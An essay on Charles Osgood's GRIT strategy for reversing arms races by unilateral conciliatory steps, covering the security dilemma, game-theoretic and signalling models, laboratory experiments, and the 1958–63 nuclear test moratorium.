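# Unilateral restraint as a way out of arms races: Osgood's GRIT, its record, and its use for AI

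## Osgood's proposal for reversing an arms race

Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction (GRIT) is a strategy for reversing an arms race without first getting the rival's agreement. One state announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out, invites the rival to show restraint in return, and takes larger steps if the rival reciprocates. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, developed the idea between 1959 and 1962, when disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union seemed to him to be stalled. Governments have since tried something like it with nuclear tests, biological weapons and tactical nuclear weapons. The same reasoning now appears in arguments about whether the United States could slow its work on AI without a promise from China.

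### How fear feeds an arms race

Suppose a state builds missiles to deter an attack. Its neighbour can count the missiles but cannot see their purpose, so it plans for the worst and builds missiles too. The first state, knowing that it meant no harm, takes the neighbour's build-up as proof of hostility and builds more.

Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) traced it to anarchy, the lack of any authority above states. Under anarchy, policies that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. He argued that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article in World Politics, draws on his work to make the point that two states can compete and damage their relations even if both want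 only security.

Osgood put more weight on how frightened people think. In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, a restatement of his views two decades later, Osgood (1983) described a habit he called psycho-logic, in which people assume that if they are good, whoever opposes them must be bad. Sending troops close to the other side's border therefore looks acceptable when we do it and dastardly when the enemy does. Stress makes this worse, because as anxiety rises people fall back on their most habitual responses, so they are least likely to find a new way out when they most need one.

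According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, Osgood told a disarmament group at Harvard in October 1961 that every cold war move induced a military reaction and "a psychological mirror image". This gave him some hope, because if each side answered belligerent moves so promptly, it might also answer peaceful ones. He pointed to the friendlier tone of American and Soviet editorials after a Soviet concession over an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane and President Kennedy's repeated assurance that U-2 spy flights had stopped.

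### Two diagnoses of the rival

Osgood's proposal assumes that the rival is afraid. If the rival is instead looking for a chance to take advantage, conciliation is the wrong response. Jervis compared the two possibilities in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). According to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, in both cases a government chooses a policy that leads towards war because it wrongly expects the policy to win compliance.

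In the spiral model, the government threatens a rival that is arming from fear. It expects the rival to back down and instead frightens it into arming more. In the deterrence model, the government makes concessions to a rival that is probing for weakness. It expects the rival to be satisfied and instead gets further demands. (Jervis himself wrote only of "deterrence"; the word "model" is a later addition. Deterrence theory as a whole is also broader than this, and much of it takes no view on how expansionist a rival is.)

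American officials of Osgood's day had mostly accepted the deterrence model. According to Langner and Winter's *The Motivational Basis of Concessions and Compromise*, the apparent failure of the agreements at Munich in 1938 and Yalta in 1945 discredited concessions for several generations of American leaders. In 1946, Clark Clifford advised President Truman that the Soviets saw compromise as weakness and that American retreats encouraged them to make "new and greater demands".

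A frightened state (a security-seeker) and a predatory one (an exploiter) may build the same missiles, which makes it hard to choose a policy toward a rival. Firmness is necessary with an exploiter but disastrous with a security-seeker. One can read GRIT as a way for a state to find out which kind of rival it faces while taking only a tolerable risk. Osgood also thought that steady conciliatory steps would put pressure on a reluctant rival to reciprocate.

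### The plan and its rules

The strategy came from a series of writings that began with *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism* (Osgood, 1959). The title of a 1960 monograph, *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction*, was an early form of the strategy's name, and the book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* followed in 1962. Osgood noticed the acronym GRIT while doodling at a conference. He generally disliked acronyms but kept this one because it suggested the determination and patience the strategy would require.

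Osgood based the design on ordinary escalation, in which a state trying to outbid its rival acts on its own initiative, provokes a response, and gradually raises the stakes. He kept this pattern but reversed its direction, so that each step lowered tension. At Harvard he offered a working definition of a unilateral initiative as an activity that is peaceful in itself and gives the other side a model for something equivalent. His examples included withdrawing from some foreign bases and making the American early-warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

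The fullest version of the rules is the list of ten that Osgood gave in 1983, with a reason for each:

1. Keep the capacity for nuclear retaliation. The arsenal then serves as a base of security from which a state can take limited risks. Osgood wanted only the minimum that deterrence requires.
2. Keep enough conventional force to answer a conventional attack at its own level. Initiatives should begin in the regions of least tension and reach the most tense ones later.
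3. Graduate the risk by the response. If the rival reciprocates, the steps grow; if it does not, they continue at about the same size.
4. Vary the fields and the places. Repeated cuts in submarines, say, would weaken one arm of the forces, and steady pressure at one spot would narrow the rival's choice of answers.
5. Make the wish to reduce tension plain, and do not mix conciliation with threats, because each destroys the credibility of the other.
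6. Announce each step some time in advance, as part of a deliberate policy. Surprise is unsettling, and a large, sudden opening move could look like a loss of confidence and tempt the rival into aggression.
7. Invite reciprocation without dictating its form. A precise demand carries an implied threat, and Osgood thought that nothing conciliates an opponent so much as its own voluntary act.
8. Carry out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. This is the best evidence of sincerity, and the state decided that it could afford the step before announcing it.
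9. Continue for a considerable period even without an answer. Osgood compared the effect to steady pounding on a nail, and conceded that the rule "raises the hackles of most military men".
10. Make the steps unambiguous and open to verification. Early on, when little is at risk, deeds with an obvious meaning can wear down suspicion, including suspicion of inspectors.

Osgood's emphasis had shifted since 1962. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quoted six rules from the book. They cover graduation, variety, sincerity, announcement with an invitation, and persistence. Under another rule, which has no counterpart in the later list, the rival should not be able to predict the field, place or time of a step before it is announced. Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher, notes that by 1980 Osgood's criteria put much more weight on protecting the initiator in case the rival defects.

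Accounts of GRIT often add that the initiator should resist encroachment firmly. This principle is not explicit in the six quoted rules or the ten of 1983, but it follows from Rules 1 and 2, since a state that has kept its forces can still resist an attempt to seize territory. It is in some tension with Rule 5. Keeping the resistance local and proportionate is probably the best the initiator can do, so that the rival does not mistake defending a border for a change of policy.

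### Four rounds between two countries

Norland and Sudria are invented countries with 1,000 nuclear missiles each. Each has 400 of its missiles on submarines that the other cannot find, and considers those 400 enough to deter an attack. Norland adopts GRIT and keeps all 400 of its submarine missiles.

| Round | Sudria reciprocates | Sudria does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Norland announces in January that it will scrap 10 land missiles in March, and does so in front of foreign inspectors. Sudria ends its bomber patrols along the border. | Norland scraps the same 10 missiles. Sudria dismisses the act as propaganda. |
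| 2 | Norland scraps 30 missiles. Sudria scraps 20 and lets inspectors watch. | Norland keeps the risk level and changes the field: it withdraws a few aircraft from a quiet region. Sudria is silent. |
| 3 | Norland scraps 80 missiles. Sudria scraps 90. | Sudria moves troops into a disputed valley. Norland blocks them, and still goes ahead with a scientific exchange that it had announced. |
| 4 | Norland scraps 150 missiles. Sudria scraps 150 and proposes a treaty. | Norland scraps 10 more missiles and repeats its invitation. |

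When Sudria reciprocates, Norland scraps 270 missiles and Sudria scraps 260. Norland takes each larger step after Sudria has responded to a smaller one. Sudria's first response is a different kind of concession from Norland's first step, which Rule 7 allows.

Norland has given up 20 of its 1,000 missiles and a few aircraft, and Sudria has not reciprocated. Norland has also learned a little about Sudria. Silence in the early rounds could come from an exploiter or from a security-seeker too suspicious to be moved by ten missiles. The push into the valley is better evidence of which one Sudria is. Osgood's rules do not set a number of unanswered rounds after which to stop. Matthew Bunn offered a way out in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), where he described GRIT's steps as small enough that a country can reverse them without major harm to its security if its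 rival does not respond.

### Neighbouring ideas

The example shows why GRIT is not unilateral disarmament, though its opponents could easily confuse the two. Norland kept the missiles that protect it. In *Unilateral Initiatives*, a 1965 critique, the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz defined unilateral disarmament as the total and rapid dismantling of a military establishment, or at least of its nuclear forces, whatever the other side does.

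GRIT also differs from negotiation. Negotiating parties have a reason to do nothing while they press each other for concessions, and neither acts until both have signed. Under GRIT, each side acts on its own and chooses its own form of restraint. Osgood wrote in 1962 that the process is "more like courtship than marriage". It may lead to a treaty, as in Norland's fourth round, but it does not have to wait for one.

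Tit-for-tat is more similar to GRIT. A player of tit-for-tat cooperates on the first move and then copies the other side's last move. Under tit-for-tat, Norland would have stopped after the first unanswered step, whereas Rule 9 has it continue. The difference matters most when an arms race is already under way, because two sides that copy each other's last hostile move will stay hostile indefinitely unless one makes a friendly move that the other's past behavior does not justify. But GRIT punishes exploitation less, since a rival that ignores Norland's steps keeps receiving them, though they stay small.

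### Two games

Game theorists have two simple models of such a contest, and only one of them supports taking a first conciliatory step. The tables below list Norland's result first and Sudria's second, and higher numbers are better.

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects, each of whom does better by informing on the other, though both would do better if both kept quiet. As an arms race it looks like this:

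| Prisoner's dilemma | Sudria restrains | Sudria arms |
|---|---|---|
| Norland restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Norland arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Sudria gets more by arming, whatever Norland does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Norland shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if Norland arms. Norland faces the same payoffs, so both arm and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint.

The assurance game changes only the ranking of the two best results:

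| Assurance game | Sudria restrains | Sudria arms |
|---|---|---|
| Norland restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Norland arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here each country does best if both stop. Sudria will stop if it expects Norland to stop, and will arm if it expects Norland to arm. Distrust alone can therefore keep both countries arming, at 2 each.

GRIT suits the assurance game because distrust is the only obstacle there, and credible restraint by one side removes it. A security-seeker has the preferences of the assurance game, while an exploiter has those of the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, an exploiter will respond to restraint by arming, however sincere the restraint is. When rounds repeat, even an exploiter may hold back if it expects to lose later cooperation by cheating. Jervis added that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is more likely when being exploited does little harm and exploiting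 brings little gain, and small steps reduce both the harm and the gain.

A rough calculation shows the advantage of starting with a small step. Suppose that the numbers are amounts, and that Norland, which would itself like to stop, thinks there is a 20% chance that Sudria is a security-seeker, which would reciprocate restraint, and an 80% chance that it is an exploiter, which would not. Both are arming now, so Norland gets 2. If Norland restrains fully, it gains 2 if Sudria reciprocates and loses 1 if Sudria does not, so the expected change is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4. If Norland first tries a step a tenth of the size, and takes the full step only after Sudria reciprocates, the expected change is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.1 = +0.32, leaving out the small gain from the trial itself. Norland can therefore expect to gain from testing Sudria even though it thinks Sudria is probably hostile.

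The weak point is the assumption that only a security-seeker would answer the small step. An exploiter that understands the plan can match that step, wait for the large one and exploit it, which puts Norland back at about −0.4. Bidgood cites a version of this objection from Nicholas Wheeler, that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who has behaved well so far will keep doing so when the stakes and the temptation are higher.

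Later theorists would say that neither Norland's first step nor Sudria's answer was a costly signal, meaning an act that shows a state's intentions because a hostile state would lose too much by performing it. An exploiter gives up almost nothing by scrapping ten missiles out of a thousand, so the act proves little about either country. In Bunn's summary of GRIT, each step is small enough to be safe yet large enough to convince the adversary of a real change. These requirements conflict, and Osgood's graduated scale is a compromise between them, with later steps that persuade more but also put more at risk.

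### A strategy in search of a theory

Osgood's ideas were poorly received in Washington. He contributed an essay to *The Liberal Papers*, a book that Republicans used against Democratic congressmen in an election year, and several of the congressmen quickly denied any part in the project. Time's *Throwing the Book* granted that the contributors were intelligent, but complained that nearly all of them blamed the cold war on American hostility towards Russia and China, when in the magazine's view Russian and Chinese hostility towards America was the cause. This is the same dispute as the one between the spiral model and the deterrence model. Osgood answered the charge that GRIT was too dangerous by arguing that escalation carried the greatest risk and that staying at a high level of tension carried some too, while with GRIT the risk "comes in small packages".

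Horowitz, who was more sympathetic, made a deeper criticism. In the subtitle of his article, he called unilateral initiatives "a strategy in search of a theory". He considered deterrence a theory because it includes a claim that armed strength produces peace. Disarmament includes a rival claim, that the powers can reach some consensus. Unilateral initiatives, he argued, are only a way of pursuing disarmament, and nothing in them explains why the Soviet Union would follow an American lead. Horowitz was discussing a group of writers that included Erich Fromm, Bertrand Russell and Mulford Sibley, and he mentioned Osgood only in a footnote.

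Horowitz thought these writers had filled the gap with assumptions. They supposed that the American and Soviet systems were growing alike, but ideology and national interest could keep the two apart even if their factories became similar. They expected extreme rationality from officials who behave irrationally under stress. They also overlooked workers in arms plants, who depended on the cold war for their livelihoods and would be frightened by a policy of restraint. Horowitz credited unilateral pressure with some part in the hot line between Washington and Moscow and in the test ban treaty. But he wanted agreements between the two powers to come first because he thought they would make unilateral steps more feasible later, whereas Osgood wanted the unilateral steps first.

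In *An Analysis of the Cold War Mentality* (1961), Osgood appealed to social science to justify GRIT. He argued that if a state kept up carefully graduated steps for long enough, public opinion inside and outside the rival country would force that country to reciprocate. He thought earlier gestures by both powers had failed because their governments used them as ammunition in the cold war, did not announce them in advance or spell out how the other side could reciprocate, and did not continue them as part of a consistent policy.

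Osgood has the stronger argument on irrationality, because his plan starts from it and aims to reduce fear so that officials can think again. His rules require a rival that would rather stop if it could do so safely, but they don't require the two social systems to converge. His appeal to public opinion is much weaker. Soviet leaders faced no contested elections and controlled their own press, so domestic pressure could hardly compel them in the way Osgood expected. *The social psychology of arms control and reciprocation*, a later attempt at a theory, instead examines how the initiator manages impressions and how the receiver interprets them.

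Horowitz's point about the arms workers stands. Osgood complained in 1983 that the military and its suppliers kept up public support with scare campaigns, timed for the congressional debates before votes on military matters. A government that began GRIT would have to continue it for months despite opposition from those interests, possibly with no response from other countries to show for it.

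## What experiments and game models say about conciliatory first moves

Psychologists began testing Osgood's idea in the laboratory in the 1960s. Experimenters usually have a participant play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent whose moves they have planned, and count how often the participant cooperates. Game theorists have asked when a rational player would make a conciliatory move and when a rational rival would believe it. The experimental results mostly support GRIT. The models give it more qualified support, because a step reassures a rival only if a player who meant to exploit that rival would have been unlikely to take it.

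### Arms races in the laboratory

The ordinary prisoner's dilemma offers only two moves, so it is a poor test of a strategy built on small steps. In the mid-1960s, Marc Pilisuk and his colleagues devised a game that let players choose how far to cooperate, with missile conversion and inspection as optional features. When 64 pairs of male students played it, some pairs became doves, some became hawks, and some stayed in between.

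In 1968, Pilisuk and Skolnick tested Osgood's proposal directly with an arms-race game played by students. They compared an opponent that only matched the student's last move with one that was slightly more conciliatory than the student had been. They also varied whether the opponent gave honest notice of its next move. Conciliation worked best when combined with honest notice.

*Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984) describes a later version of the game, in which a player could ask to inspect the other's arms before each move, refuse such a request, or launch a "sudden death" surprise attack. Pilisuk treated inspection partly as a way to communicate, since a player who allows it reveals something about their intentions.

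Much of the other evidence comes from Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University. In 1978 he reviewed the laboratory work on Osgood's proposal in Psychological Bulletin and judged it broadly favourable. His own experiments typically had three blocks of ten trials. The simulated opponent cooperated half the time in the first block, which gave the subject some reason to be wary, followed the strategy being tested in the second, and cooperated on every trial in the third. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (1979), Lindskold used this design with 96 subjects, half of them women. In the middle block, the opponent either continued to cooperate half the time or announced a conciliatory strategy and carried it out, with some retaliation.

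The most informative comparison comes from *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais, 1983), which sorted 87 subjects into cooperators and competitors. In the middle block, the opponent followed GRIT, played tit-for-tat, or cooperated every time. Only GRIT drew cooperation, including from the competitors.

The subjects who met constant cooperation did not respond in kind, even after ten generous moves in a row. After an erratic start, unexplained generosity may have looked like luck or foolishness, and a prisoner's dilemma rewards people for exploiting either. Afterwards the competitors rated people in general as more competitive and less truthful than the cooperators did. Some of what looked like greed may therefore have been distrust, which Osgood designed GRIT to reduce.

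*Response of Cooperators and Competitors in a Simulated Arms-Race* (Stone, 1996) also found, with 40 subjects, that cooperative and competitive players both responded cooperatively to GRIT, and to about the same extent. All of them faced GRIT, so the experiment cannot show that GRIT did better than another strategy would have. Kuhlman and Marshello (1975) found that plain reciprocity does not get competitive players to cooperate. If GRIT does, it has an advantage with competitive rivals, where a government would most need one, but the evidence for this comes from a few small samples.

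### What each rule adds

GRIT in these experiments combined announcements, generosity and some retaliation, so its success does not show which of them mattered. *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (Betz, 1991) varied communication separately from strategy. Forty men and forty women played a six-choice game against an opponent that followed either GRIT or tit-for-tat and either communicated or did not. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat overall, and GRIT with communication drew the most of the four combinations. That combination may account for most of GRIT's overall advantage. If so, generosity without an explanation adds little, as the 1983 results for unconditional cooperators had already suggested.

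The wording of an announcement may also matter. In *Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (1981), Lindskold and Finch tested 48 subjects, who received either no note or one of two handwritten notes from their opponent after the tenth trial. One note offered cooperation conditionally, in effect "If you cooperate, I will", and the other promised it outright. This experiment and a later study by Lindskold, Han and Betz support the view that people reciprocate more when the initiator explains a step as an attempt to reach mutual cooperation.

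Osgood's insistence on keeping a strong arsenal also has some support. In experiments by Lindskold and Bennett and by Michener and colleagues in the 1970s, people reciprocated most when the initiative came from someone more powerful and least when it came from someone weaker. A powerful player is harder to exploit, and its generosity looks more sincere because it has less need to win favour.

The evidence on retaliation is mixed. In one experiment, an opponent answered the subject's penalties with weaker, equal or stronger ones, then made a series of honest promises to cooperate. Subjects who had met equal retaliation were more cooperative at first, but the difference faded, presumably because the opponent did nothing when subjects exploited its promises. An opponent that had never retaliated did not do significantly worse. A later experiment with 120 subjects found no gain from adding tit-for-tat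 to GRIT. Psychologists gathered much less evidence on Osgood's advice to continue making conciliatory moves when the other side does not respond and to make them in different areas, although these are two of the rules that most distinguish GRIT from ordinary bargaining.

Experiments with scripted opponents don't show whether real people would follow the script. In a doctoral thesis at McMaster University, Santa Barbara (1972) studied how pairs of real players came to cooperate or fight in several games. The pairs that reached a high level of cooperation used what Santa Barbara calls "cautious trust", a mixture of cooperative signals and firmness. They adopted this approach, which is close to GRIT, without being told to.

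### Why tit-for-tat wins tournaments and loses to errors

Lindskold's results seem to contradict the best-known finding about the prisoner's dilemma. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs for a tournament. Each program played every other for 200 moves. On each move, both programs earned 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won both this tournament and a larger second one. Nicole Player writes in *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* that thousands of works have since recommended tit-for-tat as the best way to breed cooperation.

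The two findings are compatible because tit-for-tat maintains cooperation well but is poor at creating it. In the tournaments, it opened each match with a friendly move, and any program willing to cooperate could do so from the beginning. In the 1983 experiment, it took over after ten trials that had already given the subject reason for suspicion.

It is also fragile when players make mistakes. Suppose that Norland and Sudria both play tit-for-tat with Axelrod's points, and that a Norland general breaks the restraint by accident in round 2:

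| Round | Norland | Sudria | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | restrains | restrains | 3, 3 |
| 2 | arms by mistake | restrains | 5, 0 |
| 3 | restrains | arms | 0, 5 |
| 4 | arms | restrains | 5, 0 |
| 5 | restrains | arms | 0, 5 |

The retaliation goes back and forth indefinitely, and both countries average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If Norland also arms by mistake in round 5, both countries arm in the same round, and they then get only 1 point each per round until another error breaks the pattern. A false intelligence report would have the same effect as a real breach.

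Generous tit-for-tat fixes this by sometimes forgiving a defection, but if it forgives too often, defecting becomes profitable. Suppose it forgives with probability *g*. A rival that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points (5 instead of 3), but loses 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3) if the other side retaliates. Defecting is unprofitable only if the expected loss, 3 × (1 − *g*), is at least 2, so *g* can be at most one third. At that rate, an accidental defection leads on average to two retaliations before cooperation resumes.

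Bixenstine and Gaebelein tested another fix for instant reciprocity on human subjects in 1971. The subjects' opponent retaliated 60% of the time after a first defection, 80% after a second and always after a third, and was equally slow to resume cooperation. Subjects cooperated more with this opponent than with one that reciprocated instantly. An opponent that was slow to retaliate but quick to forgive did badly, because subjects could exploit it, make one friendly move, and then exploit it again. GRIT forgives far more than a third of the time, and relies on small steps to limit the damage from exploitation.

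### What an answer reveals

Unlike the entrants in Axelrod's tournaments, who all knew the payoffs, a government considering restraint does not know what its rival wants. But it can revise its estimate after seeing how the rival responds to a small step.

Suppose Norland gains 3 if both countries restrain themselves fully and loses 2 if Sudria exploits its restraint. If *p* is the chance that Sudria is a security-seeker, Norland expects to gain from full restraint when 3*p* > 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.4. Norland estimates *p* at 0.3, so it expects to lose from full restraint and takes a small step instead.

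In this example, 30 of 100 possible rivals are security-seekers and 70 are exploiters. If 80% of the security-seekers and 20% of the exploiters answer Norland's step, that makes 24 security-seekers and 14 exploiters. An answer therefore raises the estimated probability that the rival is a security-seeker to 24/38, or 0.63, which justifies a larger step. But if the step is so easy to answer that 70% of exploiters do so, 49 exploiters answer along with the 24 security-seekers. The estimate then rises only to 24/73, or 0.33, which is still below 0.4.

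| | 20% of exploiters answer | 70% of exploiters answer |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after an answer | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Estimate after silence | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Expected result of full restraint after an answer | +1.2 | −0.4 |

With these numbers, an answer justifies going further if no more than about 51% of exploiters would give it. Four answers in a row that each give up little would take Norland past 0.4 if they were independent evidence, but they aren't, because an exploiter waiting for the large concession would give all four.

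The example also helps explain Osgood's rule about persisting through silence. He expected even a frightened rival to distrust the early steps. If only 30% of security-seekers and 10% of exploiters would answer the opening move, silence lowers the estimate only from 0.3 to 0.25, and another small step may be worth taking. In the left-hand column, by contrast, one silence cuts the estimate to 0.10, and persistence looks foolish.

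An initiator's strategy can affect how often exploiters reciprocate. *Trust Cooperation and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* presents a model in which strict reciprocity gives hostile states a strong reason to behave well, which makes their good behaviour less informative. A state that reciprocates less strictly learns more from the other side's cooperation but gives up the short-term benefits of cooperating with hostile states. GRIT has the same problem because it promises larger concessions if the other side reciprocates.

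### How large a step must be

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) models how trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Both types lose the same amount when they are exploited, but an untrustworthy player also gives up a profit by cooperating, because it could have exploited the other side instead. There should therefore be costly signals that a trustworthy player will risk sending and an untrustworthy one will not.

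*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) models two players who deal first with a minor issue and then with a major one. On each issue, they choose at the same time whether to cooperate. On the major issue, a security-seeker gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other player, while an exploiter gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting the other player. Either type gets 0 if both defect and −1 if the other exploits it. The payoffs on the minor issue are these numbers multiplied by *a*, its size relative to the major issue. Each player believes with probability *t* that the other is a security-seeker.

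Suppose security-seekers cooperate on the minor issue, exploiters do not, and players then trust whoever cooperated. This pattern can last only if neither type wants to act like the other.

- An exploiter that defects at once expects 2*at*. If it pretends to be friendly, it expects *t*(*a* + 2) − (1 − *t*)*a*, since it can cheat a trusting rival on the major issue but loses *a* if the rival is another exploiter. Pretending does not pay when *a* is at least 2*t*.
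- A security-seeker that cooperates expects *t*(2*a* + 2) − (1 − *t*)*a*. If it defects, it expects only *at*, because the rival will then distrust it. Cooperating pays when *a* is at most 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), for any *t* below one half.

| Trust (*t*) | Smallest step that deters pretence | Largest step a security-seeker will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

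Kydd concluded that genuine security-seekers can always find a way to reassure each other, because a suitable first step exists at every level of trust. His result contradicts offensive realism, which holds that states must assume the worst about one another. But the range of suitable steps narrows as trust falls. At 10% trust, the first step must be worth between a fifth and a quarter of everything at stake later. Pretenders would also take a slightly smaller step, security-seekers would be afraid to take a slightly larger one, and no government can measure the stakes that precisely. A typical opening step in GRIT is far below this range.

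### Kydd's model with real players

Yoder and Haynes tested the model at Purdue University on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. The computer paired players at random and gave each the payoffs of a security-seeker or an exploiter. Players knew their own type and the probability (one third, one half or two thirds) that the other player was a security-seeker. The minor issue ranged from one fifth to twice the size of the major one. After the first round, players guessed the other's type and earned 50 cents if right.

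The pattern matched Kydd's theory. Pairs of security-seekers cooperated on the major issue most often when the first step was of intermediate size. Security-seekers made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first step was smallest and nearly 85% when it was largest, but at the largest size they seldom risked cooperating. If about half of the players were security-seekers, a cooperative move was at most one and a half times as likely to come from a security-seeker as from an exploiter at the smallest stakes, and more than five times as likely at the largest. In the Norland example, the corresponding ratio is 1.1 when exploiters answer 70% of the time and 4 when they answer 20%. Small first steps in the laboratory thus gave players little evidence of each other's motives, much as the pessimistic version of the example assumes.

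Cooperation fell far short of what the theory predicted. Pairs of security-seekers should have cooperated fully on the major issue in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and step size. Their best rate, averaged over the levels of trust, was just over 40%, and even with high trust it reached only 54%. When trust was low, they failed 60–80% of the time at intermediate stakes.

Much of this came from players being too pessimistic. They defected 43% of the time when a rational security-seeker should have cooperated in the first round. When trust was high and the first step was 0.6, defecting earned them an expected 65 cents, while cooperating would have earned 91. Compared with players who had cooperated, defectors raised their trust less after seeing the other player cooperate, and they guessed the other's type correctly less often (65% of the time against 79%). Osgood's view that frightened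 people cling to suspicion describes these players better than Kydd's theory does.

### From students to governments

Such results may not apply to heads of government. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz found in 2006 that undergraduates and military officers made different choices and handled uncertainty differently. Yoder and Haynes reply that those subjects were responding to realistic stories, and that the differences should be smaller in an abstract game with clear incentives. They add that if students are less rational than policymakers, it is more impressive that the students behaved in the direction the theory predicts. They admit that the same argument weakens their other finding, because experienced officials might come closer to the predicted amount of cooperation. They still think the burden of proof now lies with those who expect reassurance to work well.

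The low stakes are a more serious problem. When an exploiter cheated a player on the major issue, the player earned nothing instead of a dollar, while a state in the same position could lose a war. Greater danger might make leaders think harder or make them more frightened. Players also read their payoffs from a table, but governments argue about what a weapon is worth and whether the rival has really given anything up. Yoder and Haynes did keep players uncertain about the rival's type, which brings their game closer to politics than an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

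The economists Davis and Holt argued that a theory which fails under ideal laboratory conditions is unlikely to explain behaviour outside, but that success in the laboratory proves much less. The favourable experimental results for GRIT are therefore limited evidence that it would work between states. They also come largely from Lindskold and his collaborators, and from subjects who had no warning of the strategy. A rival government's advisers can read Osgood's rules in advance, so an exploitative state would probably reciprocate low-stakes steps more often than an unprepared subject would.

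## The nuclear test halts of 1958 to 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried restraint without a treaty before Osgood had finished his book. They stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while their diplomats negotiated, and the halt lasted until the Soviet Union began a huge series of tests in September 1961. In June 1963 President Kennedy promised to stop testing in the atmosphere. A treaty followed within eight weeks, and writers sympathetic to GRIT have cited the events of that summer as evidence for it ever since.

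### The halt of 1958

By the mid-1950s nuclear tests were embarrassing the governments that conducted them. An American test in the Pacific in 1954 exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radioactive fallout, and protests spread around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) collects the American records of what followed. In May 1954 President Eisenhower told his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians on the spot.

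At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union put pressure on Eisenhower by announcing that it was halting its own tests, though it reserved the right to resume if the other nuclear powers did not follow. Eisenhower waited for a conference of scientists to report on how to detect tests. On 22 August, the day after it finished, he offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Talks on a permanent ban would open on 31 October. All three countries hurried through some last tests in September and October before the general halt began, so the first Soviet halt lasted only about six months.

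Both sides' strategy differed from pure GRIT. Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, call it conditional reciprocity, in which the initiator announces its restraint but specifies what the rival must do in return, whereas Osgood wanted the rival to choose its own response. Still, each government acted on its own declaration, without a signed agreement or inspectors.

Both also had selfish reasons to stop. A working group under the physicist Hans Bethe advised Eisenhower that by the end of 1958 the United States would probably be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon, so a ban would preserve that lead. State Department analysts thought the Soviets saw a ban as an easy way to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Lewis Strauss, who had just stepped down as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, considered the decision a triumph for the Russians. Eisenhower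 told him that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future".

### The argument over inspectors

Both governments said they meant the moratorium to help them negotiate a permanent ban on all tests. The obstacle was underground testing, because the instruments of the time could not easily distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The scientists who met in 1958 had concluded that 170 control posts would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and how to decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

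In January 1959 the American side announced that its latest underground tests showed such tests were harder to detect than the scientists had thought. Soviet delegates treated the news as a diversion. A week later John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, admitted to Eisenhower that the reversal would look to the Soviets like "a breach of faith". The new figures were wrong because an Air Force office had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and it kept its work so secret that nobody found the error for several years. This honest mistake looked like bad faith, much as Jervis's spiral model would predict.

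Soviet resistance to inspection could also be misread. Americans who feared cheating saw it as a plan to cheat, but Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he resisted because inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion that they would spy had some basis, since Eisenhower hoped inspection would put qualified observers inside a closed society. By early 1963 Kennedy was willing to consider five or six inspections a year and Khrushchev two or three, but they could not close even that gap.

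### September 1961

Khrushchev ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin and under pressure from his military. The Soviet government justified the decision by citing the tests that France had begun in 1960. Goodby recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that Moscow saw the French bomb as a Western asset. The new Soviet series included an explosion of more than 50 megatons, the largest in history. Kennedy resumed underground tests in mid-September and atmospheric tests the following spring.

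The Soviet Union exploited the moratorium, but only to a limited extent. Either side could end the halt at will, and the Soviet Union did so openly. It gained a lead of at least half a year in atmospheric testing, partly because Kennedy chose to delay American atmospheric tests. Kennedy was also under heavy pressure from the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories to resume testing, and might have done so if Khrushchev had waited. But a long series of tests takes time to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have prepared this one while the negotiators were still talking in Geneva.

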